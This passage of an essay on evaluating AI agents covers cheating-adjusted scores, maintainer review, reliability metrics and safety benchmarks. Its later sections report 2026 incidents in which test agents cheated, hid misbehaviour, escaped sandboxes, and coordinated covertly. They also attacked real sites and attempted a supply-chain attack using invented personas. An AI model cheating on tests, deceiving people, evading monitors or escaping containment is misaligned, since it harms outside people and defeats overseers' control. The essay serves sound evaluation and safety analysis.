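The differences come from how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose an agent attempts 20 long tasks. It solves eight properly, fails four and cheats on the other eight. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 67% if they leave out the eight attempts that involved cheating, and 80% if they count cheating as success.

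When cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the agent completes tasks by permitted means even though it could cheat. A buyer mostly wants this figure, since a program that passes its tests only because the agent looked up the answers is no use to a customer. The score may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of the eight tasks properly if it had found no way to cheat.

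Leaving out the attempts in which the agent cheated is closer to the advice of Harding and Sharadin, who would score a model only on attempts where it was trying to do the task. This works if the tasks on which the agent cheats are about as hard for it as the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the easier ones and the success rate comes out too high. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this rule also left METR with no data on several long tasks that were important to the estimate, and the upper end of the interval was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

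If cheating counts as success, the score measures how well the agent can get a passing mark by any means. Cheating takes skill, and someone testing for cyber capabilities might well want to measure it, because finding a flaw in a test environment resembles finding one in other software. But a pass obtained by cheating does not show that the agent could have done the long programming job in the task description.

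If METR caught all the cheating, the agent's ability to solve the tasks properly lies between the lowest and highest results. In the invented case, that range is 40% to 80%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it is 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, a factor of about 24. If METR missed any cheating, even 11.3 hours would be too high.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It does not trust its tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours, and the two higher numbers are far above that. The lowest has an interval that extends to 40 hours. METR also believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might have a different horizon under slightly different instructions.

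The choice of rule also changes how the model ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a result of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR relied mostly on other evidence, benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

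Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by closing the loophole and running the test again. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public scoreboard, describes how its team did this with GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Agents could open a file containing the correct answer, and in many cases they went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked the known copies.

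Repairing the test gives a more accurate measure of ability, but only if the evaluators find every loophole. It also removes evidence of what the agent does when it has a chance to cheat, which a company would want before giving the agent real work.

### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

An agent can follow all the rules of a test and still produce poor work. METR (2026) compared the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts.

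Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers, and METR did not tell them which changes were written by humans and which by AI.

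The projects had accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect and scaled the agents' scores to it, so an agent whose changes the maintainers would accept on 34% of the problems gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

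Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or failed to fix the original problem despite passing the tests. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but much of its improvement came from changes that the maintainers rejected for quality alone.

The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could be from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. At 54%, the average gap between the maintainers and the tests would shrink from 24 points to about 15. There is still good evidence of a gap, but its exact size is uncertain. METR also found signs that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically clear when METR included only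 models that were the best available at their release.

The agents may still be able to write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer objects. METR thinks better prompts and elicitation could probably fix many of the faults. So the maintainers' score may understate the best work the agents could have done, even though the automatic score overstates how useful their submitted work was. METR has not repeated the study with models from 2026, which may do better on both scores.

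### Succeeding more than once

A person who relies on an agent every day also needs to know whether it will do as well tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide this question into four parts:

- Consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
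- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in the narrow sense of how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

This is broader than what McFadyen and colleagues meant by reliability in the compute study, which was only how often an agent solved the tasks it was capable of solving.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. It then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with deliberate faults in its tools, and with dates, names and other data in different formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

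Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. On Princeton's scoreboard of the same team's results, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their reliability from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents dealt well with technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but several did noticeably worse when someone rephrased the request. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they are not much better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from one run to the next.

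The comparison with accuracy depends heavily on how they define the measures. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)².

Outcome consistency is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. If an agent goes from solving a task one time in five to solving it half the time, it becomes more useful, but its consistency falls from 0.36 to 0. This is why the least accurate agent on the scoreboard, at 16.7%, has a higher outcome consistency (0.80) than an agent that is right 71.1% of the time (0.71). It may also help explain why McFadyen and colleagues found clearer gains in reliability, since their measure rises whenever an agent succeeds more often.

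Predictability has the opposite problem, because it can improve without the agent knowing any more about its own mistakes. The overall score uses

1 − the average of (c − y)²,

where c is the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task scores 0.43 if it solves 30% of them and 0.83 if it solves 80%. It gives no warning of failure in either case. The agents' real scores for predictability run from 0.43 to 0.84, so much of that improvement could have come from accuracy alone.

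Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but across the 15 agents on the scoreboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so the two are hard to separate in practice. The finding that reliability has improved slowly still holds, because if part of the small gain is just higher accuracy, the remaining improvement is even smaller. But the difference between 63 points of accuracy and 0.18 of reliability is easy to overstate, because an agent that fails every task still gets full marks for consistency, so the reliability scale starts high.

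Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. Suppose each wrongly decides 100 of 1,000 refund requests. If one makes all its mistakes on requests involving foreign currencies, the company can send those to a person. If the other's mistakes follow no pattern, the staff would have to check all 1,000. The researchers accept that a perfect agent would also be reliable, since it would be consistent and have no failures to predict, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect.

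Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, a post about their research, that unattended, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They concede that if the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect that to happen, because they think going from 90% to 99% reliability is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. This is plausible, but their data do not test it. They also used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, and a different scaffold might make the same models more or less consistent.

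### Counting only the runs that keep to the rules

One way to bring conduct into a score is to give credit for a task only if the agent finished it without breaking any stated rule. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call this *completion under policy*. For each task t, let Cₜ be 1 if the agent completed it and 0 otherwise, and let Vₜ be the number of rules it broke. The score over T tasks is

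CuP = (1/T) × the number of tasks with Cₜ = 1 and Vₜ = 0.

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of them. Its ordinary completion rate is 60%, and its completion rate under policy is 40%. A more careful agent might complete only 45 tasks and break a rule in three of them, which gives rates of 45% and 42%. The more careful agent completes fewer tasks overall but slightly more without breaking a rule.

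The benchmark has 375 tasks in three business web applications, for managing software projects, an online shop and customer records. Levy and colleagues attached 3,057 rules to the tasks. An agent may have to ask before deleting a customer's record, stay out of financial reports, or leave a field empty rather than invent a bank account number. The company's rules take priority over what the user wants.

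The three agents tested completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. They therefore broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed, and an ordinary benchmark would have counted those tasks as successes too. The agents are now old, so the method matters more than the percentages.

Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. More rules give an agent more chances to break one. But tasks with many rules may also be harder to complete, so the rules may not account for the whole drop.

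The score penalizes all violations equally, so an agent that forgets to ask for confirmation loses as much credit as one that deletes the wrong record. It also leaves out what happens in tasks that the agent does not complete. In the example above, the first agent could have broken rules in all 40 of its unfinished tasks without changing either of its scores, although an agent can do a lot of damage without finishing a task. Levy and colleagues therefore report a separate risk ratio, which divides the number of violations of each kind by the number of rules of that kind.

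### Do safety scores follow capability?

A study of performance alone would leave out much less if more capable agents were automatically safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), an influential paper on language models, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a summary of their general capabilities. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

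The evidence on agents is more mixed. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones in a simulated environment, and found no simple relationship between capability and safety. The two models it rated most capable were versions of the same Qwen3 model. The standard version refused 74% of the harmful tasks, while the version trained to reason at length refused only 27%.

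Ma and colleagues also observed that some agents refused more often on tasks with many steps. They attribute this to a lack of skill, because an agent that can't plan a long task may give up in a way that looks like a refusal. Such an agent would become more dangerous as it became more capable, even if its willingness to comply with harmful requests stayed the same.

Anyone who treats a low rate of harm as good conduct risks being misled, because agents may refuse tasks that are too difficult for them. But the paper by Ma and colleagues is weak evidence that difficulty explains these results. When they gave the agents the right tool for every step, which removed most of the planning, all eight models refused more often. If difficulty had been causing most of the refusals, making the tasks easier should have reduced them. Seeing the tool may have made the harm more obvious. The paper's reference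 list also still contains placeholder entries, which is another reason for some caution.

A single ranking of agents by safety may not exist. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 such benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. The four cover harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, and agents that break constraints while pursuing a goal. Li and colleagues then measured how far the four rankings agreed, using Kendall's W:

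W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of models. Each model's four ranks are added to give a total, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if the rankings are identical, and 0 if a high rank on one benchmark is always balanced by a low rank on another.

The result was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so Li and colleagues found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so these four agreed slightly less than chance would predict. Knowing a model's position on one benchmark barely helped predict its position on the others. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Risky-Bench* that models which seemed safe when given openly malicious tasks could still be vulnerable during everyday jobs such as ordering food.

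Good benchmarks can rank models differently, because a model may be good at refusing to help criminals and poor at noticing a hidden instruction. But the differences are evidence that capability does not determine all of these scores in the same way. If it did, the most capable models would be near the top of every ranking, or near the bottom of every one, and W would be high.

A more capable model sometimes takes more actions that its evaluators did not ask for. According to The Next Web, AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so neither figure measures how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

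Astra might be more inclined to go beyond its instructions, or it might be better at finishing what it starts. The share of runs in which an agent completes such an action is the share in which it tries, multiplied by its success rate when it tries. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%, and the whole difference would be due to capability. An evaluator has to count failed attempts as well to separate the two explanations. But for someone whose systems might be among the targets, the share of runs in which the agent completes the action is more important.

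### When performance alone is enough

All these additions make a study more expensive. Rabanser and colleagues needed about 500 benchmark runs for an earlier round with 14 models and two benchmarks, or roughly 18 for each pairing of model and benchmark. An ordinary accuracy score needs one. METR had to recruit maintainers and pay them by the hour, while automatic tests cost almost nothing to repeat. Most researchers may be unable to afford a full study of reliability on long tasks that cost hundreds of dollars per attempt.

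Results are also harder to compare when people judge the work. Two laboratories that run the same automatic tests in the same scaffold should get similar results, but the maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. METR objects to taking a score of 60% to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real software problems, but it does not conclude that people should stop using benchmarks to compare models.

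People can also agree that an agent completed a task but disagree about how badly it behaved. In the safety measure used by Rabanser and colleagues, a task with a serious violation, such as the loss of data, counts four times as much as one with a minor violation. A bank might want the ratio to be a thousand to one. Companies would also disagree about what counts as a violation, since one shop may allow an agent to issue refunds without asking while another forbids it. Someone who publishes only the completion rate leaves these choices to the reader.

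As Kapoor and colleagues argued, good conduct is also harder to interpret than success. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for capability because it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It saw the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, which suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide it rather than to behave better.

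These are good reasons to publish studies of performance alone, but such studies still involve some judgement about conduct. METR had to decide what counted as cheating before it could calculate a horizon. Evaluators face the same decision with any test that can be passed in a way its designers did not intend, and those who never look at the runs count such passes as successes by default.

A performance score works well for comparing models or scaffolds under the same conditions, tracking progress over time, and finding out early that something has become possible. These uses are little affected if the agent fails half the time or writes untidy code, as long as the evaluator has checked that the successes are real. But the score is a poor guide to how much work an agent will save, because somebody has to review and repair what it produces, and an even worse guide to whether the agent can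 be left to work unattended.

Evaluators can make a performance study more useful, without turning it into a study of risk, by reporting how many successes involved cheating or a broken rule and giving the score with and without those successes. They already have the records of the runs, which contain this information. Readers can mostly ignore a small difference between the two scores, but if the scores are as far apart as 11 hours and 270 hours, a reader who saw only one would be badly misled.

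## Can measuring maximum performance itself cause harm?

A capability test can cause harm if it lets an agent act on real systems. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test run by AISI acted against real people and organisations. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters to get closer to the models' maximum performance, which was common practice at the time.

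Giving an agent internet access and disabling its refusals brings a test closer to what a real attacker could get from the model. But refusals and limits on access would also stop the agent from harming people outside the test. Without them, the public depends for protection on the test's isolation, the people monitoring it and the agent's own tendencies.

Good elicitation adds to the danger in other ways. Evaluators choose tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, and an agent that can't find a permitted solution may look for a forbidden one. Evaluators also run the agent many times. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, there is a 63% chance of at least one such failure in 10,000 runs.

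### The AISI incident

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network that agents try to break into, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but they could use the open internet to download tools.

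On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then searched all 122 runs using automated scans and expert review, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
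|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would do this elsewhere. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

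The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The agent researched the maintainers of a public open-source project, proposed a change containing malicious code, and posed as several invented people who pressed a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

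The maintainer rejected the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the actions had limited effects outside the test. It admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI attributes this behaviour to the agents' persistence in trying to solve a hard task. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible to complete within its intended scope. But some agents went beyond that scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

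AISI had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' account of the institute's technical report. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models trained to behave well, and they might not have been enough. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes an internal review by Anthropic, which found it very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun, even after telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to act this way.

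AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. This matters for judging the model's propensities, because an agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise may lie more freely. The agent's belief makes little difference to the maintainer, who gets the same messages either way.

### What safer tests may miss

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most testing. It had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. By 12 October, it was evaluating the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models,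 minister says*.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is building finer controls over what agents can reach. These controls may lower scores, because an agent limited to approved websites can't fetch an unusual tool or read an obscure manual that a real attacker would find. Local copies of public software would restore some realism, but only if the evaluator correctly predicted what the agent would need.

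Evaluators could estimate how much the approved list lowers performance by running harmless tasks with the open internet and again with the list. If agents solved 60% of the tasks with the open internet and 54% with the list, evaluators might add six percentage points to the safety margin for the dangerous tasks. The correction would be rough, since breaking into a network may depend more on outside information than the harmless tasks do.

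Deception is harder to test safely. Real attackers deceive people, but an evaluator can't let an agent deceive strangers who haven't agreed to take part. A fully simulated test, like the one AISI later gave GPT-6 Astra, could use simulated maintainers instead. But the simulated people might be easier or harder to fool than real ones, and the agent might notice that they are artificial.

Live monitoring can also reduce performance by interrupting legitimate work. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a filter that Anthropic introduced in August. If the filter detects an agent aggressively probing its environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If such a filter wrongly flagged one action in 500, an agent that took 1,000 actions would have about an 86% chance of a false alarm,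 so most runs of that length would end early. Pausing the run until a person checks the alarm would preserve more of the agent's performance, but it would need staff on call.

Monitoring can also fail to stop real misconduct. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models got around network filters during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

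Checking that every task can be solved by the intended route hardly makes a test less realistic. It should also make the scores more accurate, because evaluators can remove the broken tasks they find.

### Deliberate access and faulty isolation

In other incidents that summer, the evaluators had not meant to let agents onto the open internet. The best-known began with an internal OpenAI test of whether agents could find and exploit software flaws. To measure raw capability, OpenAI had switched off its safety filters and reduced the agents' refusals, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026). The agents were supposed to use the network only to install software packages, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

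*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is METR's account, published on 26 August after six days of work at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole benchmark, and they spent the following days trying to get the scorer to accept it. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and quotes a security adviser who blames the incident largely on roughly 200 impossible tasks.

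When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs, it found three cases in which its models had reached real organisations from a third party's misconfigured test environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. In one of the three cases, the model published a malicious software package that real machines downloaded and ran.

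OpenAI disclosed a similar case from a test by Irregular. Its model was given a fictional target whose name matched a real website, and it attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular later said that the incidents its customers disclosed all stemmed from one fault in a single test scenario.

Three runs in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, compared with one in 12 at AISI. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic's models behaved far better, because most of the runs may have offered no route to the internet. Anthropic's review also missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed on 9 September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). In that incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task unsolvable by giving its target the wrong address, then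 looked for other ways to reach the target.

| Test | Intended internet access | What went wrong | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | Open | Agents misused access they had been given | Limit access and watch how agents use it |
| Anthropic's three cases | None | The environment was connected by mistake | Check the connections before testing |
| OpenAI's internal test | Software installation only | Agents broke through the isolation | Build stronger isolation and test it against capable agents |

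AISI knew the agents had internet access, so it could have weighed the danger in advance. An evaluator who wrongly believes a test is sealed off from the internet has no reason to consider that danger. The agent may make the same mistake, as OpenAI's model did in the Irregular test. Its behavior is then weaker evidence of how it would treat a target it knew was real.

### Tests with other purposes

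Tests of alignment can carry this hazard too. Epoch AI's report on events at its own website in October 2026 concerned one such test. So leaving a model's safeguards on and studying what it tends to do would not, by itself, make a test safe for outsiders.

An agent can cause harm without working at the limit of its ability. The Associated Press describes an incident on 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a false tip. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

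In each of these cases, the agent could act on the outside world. Disabled safeguards and very hard tasks probably increase the danger, but we can't tell by how much from these incidents, because the models, tasks and access all differed.

### Is the separation at fault, or the containment?

The incidents can be read as evidence that measuring capability separately from risk was a mistake, or at least that each capability test needs its own risk assessment. A test is a real use of the agent, with a user, tools, access and people who could get hurt. If evaluators consider these factors only at a later stage, the harm may happen before then.

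The AISI case is the best evidence for this view because the isolation did not fail. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and acknowledged that it did not reassess that risk quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it had published a post reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

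The difference between models also suggests that open access was not the only cause. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models never did in 44 runs. But zero in 44 is compatible with a true rate of about 6.6%, and weaker models may not have been able to attempt such an attack.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One reason is that a stronger sandbox would not remove tendencies the models learned in training. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's own investigation found that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another.

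The other reading is that the distinction between capability and risk is sound, but the evaluators contained their agents badly. A chemist who tests an explosive behind too thin a wall has made a safety mistake, but the measurement can still be correct. Anthropic's cases fit this reading well. They began with a configuration error, which a developer can fix without changing what the test measures. AISI knew how to restrict access, because it already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations. Both organisations resumed testing after improving their controls.

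The two readings overlap more than they seem to, since someone can define capability without reference to harm and still insist on a risk assessment before switching the agent on. They disagree mainly about whether better containment will be enough. The comparison with chemistry is imperfect here because an agent, unlike a compound, can search for ways out of containment. How strong the containment must be depends partly on the agent's ability to escape, which the evaluator may not know until after the test.

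Evaluators can reduce the risk of harm during testing by giving an agent little access at first and adding more only when earlier runs give them reason to think it is safe. The early runs might still miss an ability that appears only with better tools. An agent that behaved well when it could not leave the test environment might also behave differently once it could.

Government guidance now recommends assessing the risks of the test itself. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, covers tests with reduced or disabled safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and access, testing emergency shutdowns, and not relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, US agencies issued voluntary practices in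 October under which evaluations should start or resume only if senior leaders accept the level of risk. Neither set of recommendations requires evaluators to stop measuring capability separately.

### Publishing the results

A test can also cause harm after it ends, because published results may reveal a flaw in somebody's software or help attackers choose the most effective model and scaffold. In June 2026, Trump administration officials asked CAISI, the US government's main unit for testing AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented an executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* presents the request as part of a wider tightening of control over AI. CAISI kept testing internally, but other researchers and people defending computer systems could no longer read new results.

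When a test exposes a particular flaw, evaluators can answer much of the objection by telling those affected before they tell the public. OpenAI told JFrog, whose software its agents had exploited, and JFrog released a fix. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and inform the users the agents had contacted. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warned Apple about their app experiment.

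The warning has to come early to be useful. OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, according to Tom's Hardware. The company had a lot to sort through, and thezvi's *What Also Happened* quotes its statement that it had notified dozens of third parties and was still identifying others. But a brief early notice is better than a full one three months later, because an affected organisation can look for damage and change its passwords before an investigation is complete.

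Evaluators can notify the people affected by a run only if they can identify that run. SC Media's commentary on testing contracts suggests recording the configuration of every evaluation, so that the evaluator can trace the affected runs if a fault is discovered later. That would help with cases like Anthropic's fourth incident, which was discovered about eight months after it happened.

Early disclosure works less well for a general ability. If an agent can deceive the maintainers of one open-source project, it can probably try the same on thousands of others, and no evaluator can warn them all privately. The evaluator can instead publish the success rate, the token budget and the kind of access the agent had, while withholding the prompts and working attack code. This would warn defenders to prepare while giving attackers less help than full publication would.

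Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the affected companies would decide whether to reveal flaws that OpenAI's agents had found in their systems, according to The Indian Express' *US govt sites as targets, evading CAPTCHAs*. Leaving the decision to them gives them time to make repairs, but a company that fears embarrassment may never tell its customers.

Outside investigators can make the public less dependent on such decisions if they have enough access. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to the week of the Hugging Face attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, but those conclusions covered only that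 week.
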